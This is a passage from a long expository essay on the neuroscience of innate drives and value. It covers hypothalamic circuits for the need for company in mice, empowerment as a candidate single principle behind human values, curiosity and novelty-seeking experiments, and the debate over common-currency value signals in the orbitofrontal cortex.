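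The finest divisions are also the least reliable. When Yao and colleagues had a computer sort cells back into their original groups, it typically placed 98% correctly at the level of subclasses and 87% at the finer level of clusters. Although the two atlases agree on a total of about 5,000 types, they often disagree about the details. Yao and colleagues found 39 types of dopamine neuron in one midbrain subclass, whereas Langlieb and colleagues counted 13 in the whole brain. Yao's atlas has 48 types of neuron that release acetylcholine, and Langlieb's has 102.

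### A cell type isn't a drive

Even a perfect count of cell types wouldn't give us the number of drives, because much of the steering subsystem keeps the body working without affecting what the animal wants. To produce swallowing, for instance, a circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order. It also has to adjust for breathing, so that food doesn't enter the lungs, and for what is in the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko estimate that the steering subsystem stores hundreds of such behaviours. Genes have to specify them all, but a person who swallowed slightly differently would have the same values.

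Some cell types are closely linked to a particular drive. Chen and Macosko cite experiments on rodents in which stimulating specific groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea or a desperate need for air. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus with electrodes. But electrodes affect everything near the tip, so the human cases can't link an emotion to a single cell type.

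In other cases the connection between neurons and behaviour is looser. According to The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, recent work suggests that neurons in the hypothalamus represent an internal state, including its intensity and duration, which then influences behaviour. Earlier experiments had encouraged the idea that each innate behaviour has its own "on" switch. For example, stimulating one cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus makes male mice attack their cagemates. Researchers who recorded hundreds of neurons in another part of the hypothalamus, across 11 behavioural states, found that combinations of cell types represented the states. Korotkova (2026), in *Balancing acts*, describes the lateral hypothalamus, which scientists once thought of mainly as a regulator of feeding, as a mixture of cell populations that influence reward seeking, stress, arousal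 and social behaviour.

One drive may therefore use many cell types, and one cell type may contribute to several drives. The atlases are still evidence against the idea that the steering subsystem is a small, uniform device, but we can't tell from them how much of its complexity is involved in reward.

### The need for company

We can't infer much about the origins of friendship or fairness from thirst and itching. Chen and Macosko claim that the steering subsystem also contains innate drives behind "higher" motives, including compassion and social bonding. So far the most detailed evidence is about a simpler social motive, the need for company.

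Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from the siblings they lived with, then reunited them up to five days later. In all six strains tested, the mice interacted more than usual after reuniting, and longer separations had a stronger effect. After five days apart, an hour together was enough to return their behaviour to normal. Hunger similarly grows with time since the last meal and subsides after eating.

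The researchers then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as it had company. Others did the reverse. Both groups responded quite specifically to isolation and reunion, rather than to food, pups or the stress of being hung by the tail.

Activating the isolation neurons with light made mice seek company even when they had been living in a group. Stimulation before a reunion made the mice more sociable afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. Silencing the neurons reduced the rebound after isolation. Mice also avoided the part of a box where the experimenters activated these neurons, so being alone seems to be unpleasant. AgRP neurons have very similar effects on eating.

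The isolation neurons contribute to both unhappiness and loss of appetite, through different connections. When the experimenters stimulated only the neurons' connections to the habenula, a region involved in negative emotions, mice avoided the place where it happened but ate and socialised as usual. Stimulating the connections to the part of the hypothalamus that contains the AgRP neurons reduced eating, but wasn't unpleasant and didn't affect social behaviour.

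The reunion neurons seem to produce social satisfaction. They connect directly to the isolation neurons, and most of them release a chemical that inhibits other cells. Activating them made isolated mice less eager for company, and mice preferred the place where the neurons were activated. The reunion neurons also have many connections to a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, and dopamine rose in the striatum when mice met again. But silencing the reunion neurons didn't make the mice more sociable, so the brain may have another way to register that the animal has had enough company.

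### How does a mouse know it's alone?

An innate detector for friends sounds hard to build, but Liu and colleagues found that genes can take a shortcut, at least in mice.

Sight made little difference to the rebound, which was similar in blind and sighted mice of the same strain. Sound and smell weren't enough to replace company. Siblings separated by a perforated barrier could hear and smell each other, but after three days they were as eager for company as mice that had been completely alone. Touch mattered much more. A drug that dulls touch made isolated mice take longer to be satisfied when they met again. Mice that lacked some types of touch neuron had a weaker rebound, perhaps because they noticed isolation less.

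The researchers then gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After running through it 30 times, the mice were less eager for company, whereas a bare tunnel had no effect. In recordings, the cloth quieted more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons. So part of the drive for company responds to soft touch, whether from another mouse or from cloth.

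This makes the innate part of the drive simpler than it looks, because a neuron that responds to gentle pressure needs far less genetic instruction than one that recognises a sibling. But touch can't fully explain the drive. Isolated mice preferred three companions to one and were less interested than usual in strangers, so what they have learned about other mice must also matter. A second strain showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. The researchers used only females, to avoid fighting and mating.

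The strains also differed a lot in how strongly they responded to isolation, which suggests that small genetic differences can change the strength of a drive. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, a 2026 review, an animal's history also shapes its social behaviour. *Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development* (2025) shows that even the timing of cell maturation in this part of the hypothalamus depends partly on the sense that detects pheromones. "Mostly innate" is therefore a better description of the steering subsystem than "hardwired".

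### Parents, and people alone for a day

Caring for young is closer to what people mean by a moral motive, because it benefits someone else. In 2018 Johannes Kohl and colleagues studied neurons in the mouse preoptic area that release the chemical galanin. As a group, these neurons were active throughout parental behaviour, but separate pools of them connected to different parts of the brain. Manipulating one pool changed how much the mice groomed pups, manipulating another changed how hard they worked to reach pups, and manipulating a third changed how much interest they took in other adults.

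Parenting therefore needs more than a reward for being near pups. Genes also have to coordinate the motive with suitable movements and a change in priorities. But the brain can organise all of this around one population of cells, so the circuit is simpler than a list of everything a parent does would suggest.

Experimenters can't study people in this way, but a 2020 study by Livia Tomova and colleagues used brain scans to look for a similar need for company. Forty people spent ten hours without social contact and, on another day, ten hours without food. After isolation they felt lonely and wanted company, and the midbrain region with many dopamine neurons responded more to pictures of people socialising. After fasting it responded more to pictures of food. The responses were stronger in people who reported stronger cravings.

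The result suggests that people miss company somewhat as they miss food. But many motives could converge in the midbrain region, so activity there doesn't show that humans have the isolation neurons found in mice. Adults have also spent decades learning how much they value company. And craving company isn't the same as caring about other people, since a lonely person might only want someone to talk to.

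### A few thousand lines

In *Book review*, an essay on a book about the hypothalamus, Byrnes estimates with low confidence that a fairly complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program). One of his reasons is that only about 25,000 genes have to build the whole brain and body.

At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 3,000 lines come to about a million bits, and the human genome holds roughly 6,000 times as much. So the genome could easily fit many more drives than a psychology textbook would typically list. One commenter on the essay concluded that human motives are probably built from a few simple elements. The commenter used to wonder how genes could give someone an interest in a particular sport, but now thinks an innate interest in fast-moving objects might be enough, after a lot of learning.

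Chen and Macosko expect a longer list of innate drives. They contrast animals with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman chess by learning all its strategies from a very short reward function, +1 for winning and −1 for losing. AlphaZero could lose as many games as it needed to, but an animal that makes a fatal mistake can't try again. They therefore think animals need separate warnings about many dangers, and they include loneliness and embarrassment among the innate human aversions.

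The number of lines also understates how much circuitry a drive needs. In pseudocode, the mouse's need for company might take two lines, one that makes isolation unpleasant and one that makes soft touch rewarding. To implement those lines, genes have to build touch neurons in the skin, a route from them to the hypothalamus, two populations of cells that respond in opposite ways, and connections from those cells to the circuits for reward, appetite and movement.

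## Could a single principle produce most human values?

Hunger, thirst and the need for company each have their own circuits, but they might still serve a common purpose. A reader of the 2024 comment suggested that this purpose could be empowerment, an agent's ability to influence its own future. Unlike most proposals of this kind, empowerment has an exact definition.

### Keeping your options open

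Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), looked for a goal that would suit any animal or robot, so that nobody would have to design a new one for each task. They noticed that chimpanzees benefit from status, people want money, and players of board games such as Othello try to keep many moves available. All of these give more options later.

Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later state:

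E = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's next action or series of actions, and S′ is the state that follows (in the 2005 version, what the agent's sensors then detect). The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent on a square grid can stay where it is or step in one of four directions. From the centre it can reach 5 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only 3 squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner, although nobody has told it that the middle is better. It can also look more than one step ahead. On an open grid, it can reach 13 squares in two steps and 61 in five.

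Having many possible futures isn't enough to give an agent empowerment, though. If the floor were so icy that every move sent the agent to one of the 5 squares at random, its empowerment would be 0, because its choices wouldn't affect where it ended up.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and calculated empowerment five steps ahead. A fixed box slightly reduced empowerment nearby because it blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised empowerment from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because the agent could also control where the box went. If the agent couldn't detect the box, being able to push it made no difference. They also suggested treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect. Empowerment then drops to 0, so an agent that maximizes it has a reason to avoid predators.

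### Cannell's case for empowerment

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that much of the complexity of human values comes from this one principle. He hopes the idea will help make AI safe.

Cannell starts from evolution, which favours animals that reproduce. A person might have children about 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds, after birth. The fastest synchronised rhythms in the brain run at about 100 cycles a second, so reproduction is about 10¹¹ cycles away. Cannell thinks no brain could plan that far ahead by predicting how each action will affect the animal's number of descendants. But health, knowledge, allies and resources help with almost any distant goal, so brains could evolve to pursue those instead.

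Cannell then derives several motives from empowerment. An agent can't control what it can't predict, so it needs to be curious. Much of what a person can achieve depends on other people, so a person needs status and influence. He explains fun similarly, and calls video games "empowerment superstimuli", meaning they offer an exaggerated form of something people already want.

Some evidence from artificial agents supports him. When researchers gave simulated agents approximate versions of empowerment as their only goal, the agents moved to the centres of rooms, used keys, escaped from predators and learned to run and hop. So one objective can produce varied behaviour, at least in fairly simple worlds.

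Cannell names two exceptions that don't follow from empowerment: sexual attraction, and the related mechanisms of empathy, love and altruism, which he says align people with their families and allies. Replying to comments, he adds a third exception for short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. He says this is why the essay's title includes the word "almost".

### Are the exceptions small?

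There are only three exceptions, but they include love and altruism, which cover most of what people mean by moral values. Friends and fairness, two standard examples of things people lastingly care about, also depend heavily on these motives. Someone who hopes a machine could acquire good values from a few principles probably cares more about love and altruism than about power or curiosity.

Empowerment doesn't explain bodily needs very neatly either. A starving animal will soon have no options, so an agent with enough foresight would eat. But saccharin rewards animals without giving them energy, and running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth made isolated mice less eager for company without giving them any new influence. Empowerment may explain why evolution favoured eating and living in groups, but nobody could work out from the formula that sweetness or soft touch would be rewarding.

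People also give up options on purpose. One commenter mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell replied that many such choices exchange one kind of power for another. The tourist spends money but gains knowledge and a good story to tell friends. This explanation is sometimes right, but relying on it makes the theory hard to test. Unless we can say how many bits of empowerment a good story adds, we can describe almost any choice after the fact as a gain.

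The theory also has to specify how far ahead an agent looks. An agent that cares only about its options in the distant future should save money and never spend it, while an agent that looks only one second ahead has no reason to save. Cannell suggests adjusting the discount on future empowerment to match human impatience. That would help, but what people want would then depend on the discount as well as the principle.

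### Does the brain calculate empowerment?

A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that his claim could mean two things. Genes might make people want empowerment, and people might then learn to value status because it empowers them. Or genes might make people want status directly, because status had given their ancestors more options and so more descendants. The commenter found it implausible that people want only empowerment and learn to want everything else as a means to it, since people and animals do things for fun or out of curiosity long before they could know that this will make them more powerful.

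Cannell answered that he mostly meant the innate version. Empowerment is too complicated to calculate exactly, so evolution had to find approximations that work early in life. The size of the problem supports him. An agent with 5 possible moves at each step has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences for its next ten steps, and a newborn doesn't yet know what any of its movements will do.

But this answer gives up most of what the 2024 commenter needed. If curiosity, fun and the wish for status are separate approximations, genes have to build each of them. Empowerment then explains why evolution favoured these drives, but doesn't reduce their number. Reproduction is an even simpler principle, and it explains these drives as well as sexual attraction and parental love, yet nobody infers that the brain has a single mechanism for maximising its number of descendants. Klyubin and colleagues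 had already noted that if evolution selects agents for empowerment, an agent needn't know anything about it, and "would just behave as though it maximizes empowerment".

Cannell does think people learn the value of some things, such as money, too quickly for a purely innate explanation, so they may also learn to estimate empowerment more directly. Ordinary reward learning could also explain this. Money leads to food, comfort and company, so a person could learn to value it the way the rat learns to value the corner near the lever, without calculating how many options it provides.

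An agent that learns must also let the world influence it. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports David Abel's proof that no agent can maximise empowerment and plasticity at the same time, where plasticity is how much an agent's observations affect what it does. The proof is about agents in general, not brains, but it suggests that a creature that has to learn can't have empowerment as its only aim.

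### Players who look for fertile ideas

People might still seek empowerment in particular situations, even if it isn't the source of all their motives. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to discover up to 720 elements. The researchers measured an element's empowerment by how many further elements it can lead to, which is a simpler measure than mutual information. Combining life with clay makes a human, which can lead to 83 further elements, whereas combining life with space makes an alien, which leads to only one.

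Players can't know the counts in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict promising combinations from the meanings of words. A mixture of two strategies described players' choices best. They preferred combinations likely to produce fertile elements (regression weight 0.38) and elements they hadn't used much (0.22). Players tended to keep playing after making fertile elements, but were more likely to stop after combinations that merely succeeded.

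The researchers then tested two smaller versions of a similar game, each with just under 100 players. One version kept the ordinary names and pictures, while the other used nonsense names and scrambled pictures but allowed the same combinations. Players again favoured fertile elements in the ordinary version, but not in the scrambled one. This shows that wanting depends on knowledge, but only in the weak sense, which everyone accepts, that people can't pursue fertile elements if they can't tell which ones are fertile.

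The results don't establish an innate drive for empowerment, because players may have sought elements that lead to many others only as a means to another goal. The game consists of making new elements, so anyone who wants to make a lot of them should prefer such elements. Players in the two smaller versions also earned money for new elements.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, 2026) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play the game Crafter with no stated objective. Players can gather food, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. People who achieved more also had higher empowerment and visited a wider variety of states. Adults who achieved more also gained more information, but this link was weak in children.

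But part of the correlation with empowerment may come from how Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment. They used only the effects that each player had experienced, treated untried actions as giving almost no control, and added up the results over all states. A player who tried more things successfully would therefore tend to score higher on empowerment, even without seeking it. A better test would compare people with an artificial agent that seeks empowerment, but the researchers didn't train one because it would have taken too much computing.

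### Curiosity about things nobody can control

If curiosity is a means to control, people should lose interest in anything they have found to be random. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*.

The participants moved through a network of pictures by choosing one of three actions at each picture. They were looking for goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. One branch of the network contained 50 pictures that didn't lead to a goal. Two of the three actions there brought up another of the 50 at random, and the third led back out.

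The random branch helps distinguish three motives that people might call curiosity. Novelty depends on how rarely someone has seen a picture, surprise on how unexpected it is after their last action, and information gain on how much it improves their understanding of the network. A person who wants novelty or surprise may keep going back to the random branch, but one who wants information should eventually get bored with it, because there is little left to learn once they know it's random.

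The experiment made one goal easy for each person to reach and the others almost impossible, so some people found the 4-franc goal at once and others found only the 2-franc goal. Those who had found 2 francs sensibly explored the most, but they spent as long searching in the last round as in the second. Some people who had already found the top prize still visited the random branch. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 30 could later draw the whole route to the goal, so they weren't simply lost. A model based on novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than models based on seeking surprise or information.

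The researchers didn't test empowerment, but one-step empowerment is easy to calculate. On the route to the money, the three actions usually led to three different pictures, which gives 1.58 bits. In the random branch, people could only choose between leaving and seeing a random picture, which gives 1 bit. An agent that maximised one-step empowerment would therefore have avoided the branch that people found attractive. Cannell could reply that a taste for novelty increases empowerment in the long run, even if it sometimes misfires. That may be true, but it would again make novelty a separate drive that evolved because it was useful.

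Modirshanechi and colleagues regard their model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, as a summary of what people did and don't claim that it describes the thinking behind that behavior. Still, in *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues had also found different roles for two of these signals. Novelty guided exploration before people found their first reward, whereas surprise increased the speed of learning.

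People sometimes avoid uncertainty. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people usually explored the option they knew less about, but chose the one they knew more about when both were very uncertain. They learned just as well and decided faster. A simple drive to gain as much information as possible wouldn't produce this pattern.

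### Information as a reward

Animals sometimes want information they can't use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave monkeys water rewards that varied in size. The monkeys preferred to find out the size in advance, although knowing it didn't get them more water. The dopamine neurons that signalled how much water to expect also signalled whether information was coming.

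Marvin and Shohamy (2016) similarly treat human curiosity as a search for information, which acts as a reward. This fits a general learning rule well, because r in the temporal-difference error can include information just as it includes juice. The monkeys could learn which cues lead to information in the same way they learn which cues lead to water. But something in the brain must still make information rewarding.

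Curiosity may involve more than one motive. A person waiting for several prizes might want to know their total winnings, or might be curious about one prize in particular. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) separated these two motives by independently varying the average size of the prizes and how uncertain they were.

Seeking novelty seems to rely on partly separate circuitry. In 2022 Takaya Ogasawara and colleagues studied monkeys that could look at a familiar object to make a new one appear. Many neurons in the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, became active when the monkeys expected a new object. When the researchers inactivated this region, the monkeys sought novelty less. Predictions of novelty came largely from a part of the temporal cortex important for recognising and remembering objects. Many of the dopamine neurons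 usually associated with reward didn't seem to control the behaviour.

So the wish to know how much water is coming and the wish to see something new may come from different mechanisms, even though both look like curiosity. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view that evolution made people want novelty for its own sake than to Cannell's derivation. Monkeys also want novelty, so the desire isn't unique to humans.

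### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory is more ambitious and tries to do without reward as a separate quantity. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors, either by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. A preference is then a prior expectation, one the brain holds before it considers the current evidence. For example, a person expects to be warm, so when they feel cold, they move closer to the fire to make the expectation come true.

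The surprise of an observation o is

surprise = −log₂ P(o)

where P(o) is the probability that the prior expectations give to it. (Free energy is an upper limit on surprise that is easier to calculate.) If a person's priors give warmth a probability of 0.99 and cold a probability of 0.01, feeling warm has a surprise of about 0.01 bits and feeling cold about 6.64 bits. A brain that keeps surprise low will therefore seek warmth. When such a brain compares plans, it also favours those likely to be informative, so the theory covers curiosity as well as comfort.

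Critics asked why a brain like this wouldn't settle in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. In 2012 Friston and two colleagues replied that animals don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so staying in one would surprise them. This answers the objection only by putting the animal's preferences into its priors. If we swap the two probabilities in the example, the same equation describes a creature that seeks cold. We can translate a reward function into priors by making P(o) proportional to e^r, where r is the reward for o, because the logarithm of P(o) then equals r minus a constant. A long list of rewards becomes an equally long list of priors, and those priors still have to come from somewhere.

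Experience couldn't supply all of an animal's preferences. If animals learned to prefer whatever they were used to, one that had been hungry all its life would be content to stay hungry. The rats that rushed to the salty lever must also have inherited part of that preference, whether we call it a reward or an expectation.

Byrnes distrusts all theories that explain the whole brain with one idea, including the idea that the brain is essentially a prediction machine. In *Re SMTM* he compares the brain to the rest of the body, where nobody feels the need for a theory that unites the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint with the kidney's filtering of blood. The comparison is a fair reason not to assume that one principle must exist, though it doesn't refute Friston.

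### One learner or several?

An animal with many needs could still combine them into a single score and learn to maximise it. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues used computer simulations to test whether this is the best design. Their agents had to find resources in a changing world to keep several bodily quantities near their set points. The rewards were based on homeostatic reinforcement learning.

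Some of the agents had a single module that learned from the combined score. Others had one module per need, and each module learned only from changes in its own need. To choose an action, a modular agent added up the value estimates from all its modules. Suppose the food module gives going left a value of 3 and going right a value of 1, while the water module gives them 0 and 4. The totals are 3 for left and 5 for right, so the agent goes right.

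The modular agents met their needs better, adapted more easily when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs increased. They also explored more, although they weren't rewarded for curiosity. The researchers think this was because each module pursued a different need, and an unmet need could lead the agent to places it would otherwise have ignored. Some exploration may therefore come from having several needs, without any drive for novelty or empowerment.

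These simulations suggest a plausible reason why separate drives would persist through evolution, but they don't show that brains have one module per need. None of the simulated agents sought empowerment. The agents with a single module had the same needs as the others, so the experiment compared ways of learning from several needs, not ways of generating those needs. Every module used the same learning rule, but the researchers had to choose the needs and their set points.

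## Is value kept apart from knowledge in the brain?

The simulated agents with one module per need chose an action by adding up value estimates from all their modules. Adding them only makes sense if the food module and the water module measure value on the same scale. Many neuroscientists think that brains have such a shared scale, which they call a common currency. According to this hypothesis, the brain gives every option of any kind a single number and picks the option with the highest number.

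If that is right, some neurons might do little except track how much things are worth, while others store what the things are and how to get them. Wants and knowledge would then occupy different cells, at least at that stage of a decision. If it is wrong, many of an animal's preferences may exist only as part of what it knows and does. (In this research, "value" means what something, such as a drop of juice, is worth to an animal when it chooses.)

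### How much apple juice is a drop of grape worth?

Most of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between a preferred juice (A) and another juice (B). The offers ranged from two drops of A against one of B to one drop of A against ten of B.

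We can infer how much a monkey values one juice relative to another from its choices between them. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that values one unit of grape juice as much as three units of apple juice.

Real monkeys are a bit inconsistent, so researchers estimate the rate by fitting a curve to hundreds of choices. Apart from a term for the order of the offers, the curve in Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, is

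P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ ln(qB/qA))

where qA and qB are the amounts on offer, and Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The monkey is therefore indifferent when the expression in brackets is 0, which gives

exchange rate = qB/qA = e^(−a₀/a₁)

The curve also measures how consistent the choices are, through a₁. Suppose the exchange rate is 3. If a₁ is 4, a monkey will choose two drops of B over one of A about 5% of the time, and four drops of B over one of A about 88% of the time. If a₁ is 2, the relative value of the juices is the same but the choices are noisier, and the figures are about 21% and 72%.

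Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of cells. Offer-value cells tracked the value of one particular juice, chosen-value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and chosen-juice cells tracked only which juice it chose. The cells responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

So these cells seem to represent value separately from movement, but they don't separate it entirely from knowledge, because an offer-value cell for grape juice responds to which juice is offered as well as how much it is worth. Only the chosen-value cells come close to representing worth alone.

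*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews later experiments in which the options also differed in delay, probability or effort. In one, by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal neurons reflected the trade-off. Juice and pictures share no natural unit, so this is the kind of result a common currency predicts.

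The cells aren't permanently assigned to particular goods, though. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that when the choices on offer changed, neurons that had encoded the value of one good switched to encoding the value of another. So genes evidently don't make juice rewarding by reserving orbitofrontal cells for it.

### Money and juice in the scanner

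Researchers studying people mostly use functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined 206 such studies, covering 3,857 participants. They wanted to separate value from arousal, which is difficult if an experiment offers only rewards. A value signal should rise steadily from a big loss to a big win, whereas an arousal signal should be high at both ends and low in the middle.

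In several regions, including the front of the insula and much of the striatum, some studies reported more activity for better outcomes and others less. This mixture fits a response to arousal, which both good and bad outcomes can raise. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low down in the middle of the frontal lobes) and the front of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value. This was true for money and for basic rewards such as juice, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome.

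This result is fairly consistent, but the method can't show that the same neurons respond to money and juice. It counts how often studies report a peak of activity within 10 millimetres of a spot, and each point in a scan covers a great many cells. As value rises, about as many individual neurons fire less as fire more, and a scan would blur these responses together.

Scans also tend to show value signals nearer the midline of the brain than the monkey recordings do, in areas with few direct connections to those where the monkey cells were found. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this puzzling. *Economic value in the Brain* later analyzed 24 studies in which 731 people bid for goods. It found that willingness to pay correlated with activity in the ventral striatum and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is on the outer side of the frontal lobe.

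### Changing a choice with electricity

Neither recordings nor scans show that these signals affect choices. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tested this by passing small currents through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex.

The cells for juice A and juice B lie close together, so a current excites both. The effects should not cancel out when the two juices differ in their range of values, because these neurons adapt to the range on offer. Suppose each group can add up to 20 spikes a second to its resting rate, and offers of A are worth between 0 and 10 while offers of B are worth between 0 and 5. One extra spike a second then stands for 0.5 units of value for A and 0.25 for B. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to each group should therefore make A seem better by 1 unit and B by 0.5, so the monkey should choose A more often. If the ranges are reversed, it should choose B more often.

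The monkeys' choices shifted in this way, which is good evidence because most side effects of a current, such as distraction, wouldn't depend on the range of offers. The researchers also checked that the monkeys weren't just falling back on the juice they usually chose.

In the 2022 experiment, Ballesta and colleagues used much weaker currents and showed the two offers one after the other. A current during the second offer made choices noisier without changing the exchange rate. The same current during the first offer had no such effect. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen the second, so the researchers concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex helps compare values as well as represent them.

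One earlier finding fits less well. Padoa-Schioppa (2013), in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, studied choices between offers of almost equal value. If offer-value cells supply the values a monkey compares, it should be slightly more likely to pick A when the cells for A happen to fire more than usual. He found no sign of this, although each cell may contribute too little for the effect to show.

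Padoa-Schioppa nevertheless draws a very broad conclusion from experiments with monkeys and juice. He told WashU Medicine, his university's medical school, that whenever a choice depends on subjective preferences, "this neural circuit is responsible for it", and that the circuit is probably involved even in choosing whom to marry.

### The case against a value signal

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses by working out a value for each option, though they don't deny that the activity of many neurons goes up and down with value. They borrow a comparison from the economist Milton Friedman, who said that a good billiards player makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, though he may know none.

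Their main objection is that researchers infer an option's value from how often an animal chooses it, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value. For example, a monkey pays more attention to a juice it likes and works harder to get it, so a neuron that tracked attention or effort could look like a value neuron. Training people to pay attention to a snack can even make them prefer it, and the activity of "value" regions changes too.

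Experimenters can control for only some of these influences. The stimulation experiments avoid part of the problem because the researchers caused the activity instead of only observing it. It's also hard to see why a boost to attention would follow the range of offers so closely.

Another objection is that orbitofrontal neurons' responses to a reward depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, these neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv say this looks like a record of which option the animal prefers, which the brain can only have after comparing the options.

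Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported the opposite in 2007. According to the Harvard Gazette, a neuron of the kind they found would respond to steak the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the 1999 result as adaptation to the range of rewards on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* adds that this adaptation would bias choices unless later stages of the decision corrected for it. It also reports that changing the range of offers did not change monkeys' preferences, so something apparently does correct for it. This explanation is coherent, but it means nobody can tell what an option is worth from a cell's firing without knowing what else has recently been on offer.

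People can also choose without any overall values. In Hayden and Niv's example, someone looking for a flat might compare two on each feature and take the one that is better on more of them, without giving either an overall score. Suppose A is the cheapest of three flats, followed by B and then C. B is the largest, followed by C and then A. C has the best location, followed by A and then B. This person will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No three scores could produce those choices, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

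Padoa-Schioppa and Cai say that people and animals usually avoid such circular choices, but that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex make them more often than others do.

### Preferring without pricing

Hayden and Niv think animals often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. The actor in an actor-critic system learns this way. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's preferences for them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent always gets the most juice it can, but its preferences no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. The critic doesn't show this either, because it only estimates how good the whole situation is.

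They cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. Later, participants had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to choose the losing one, even though it could only cost them money. They could have done this because they had learned to pick one option and avoid the other in each pair, or because they had stored each option's value relative to the other in its pair, so the result doesn't rule out values altogether.

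If Hayden and Niv are right about most everyday choices, values and capabilities are more closely intertwined than they would be if they only shared brain tissue. A preference for one button over another would be part of the skill of pressing buttons, and the brain would have no separate record of each button's worth that anyone could find or change.

Animals can't always rely on learned policies, however. The rats that rushed to the salty lever, for example, had only learned to avoid it, so their brains must have worked out a new value for it. Hayden and Niv accept that brains can calculate values when they need to, but deny that animals usually choose this way.

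### Does 0.1 plus 0.1 make 0.2?

They also propose a test of whether neurons use a common currency. If so, two pictures that each predict 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce about the same response as a different picture that predicts 0.2, even if the monkey has never seen the two together. Neurons that merely recognise each picture would not be expected to respond this way. Ideally, the response would also stay the same when experimenters changed the monkey's preference without changing the juice, such as by showing it one picture more often.

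In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this. It isn't clear that anyone has done exactly this since, but some experiments come close. In Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, monkeys chose between bundles that each contained two rewards. When a monkey liked two bundles equally, a single neuron responded similarly to both, although the amounts of juice differed. It responded more strongly to a better bundle, even if it contained less of one reward.

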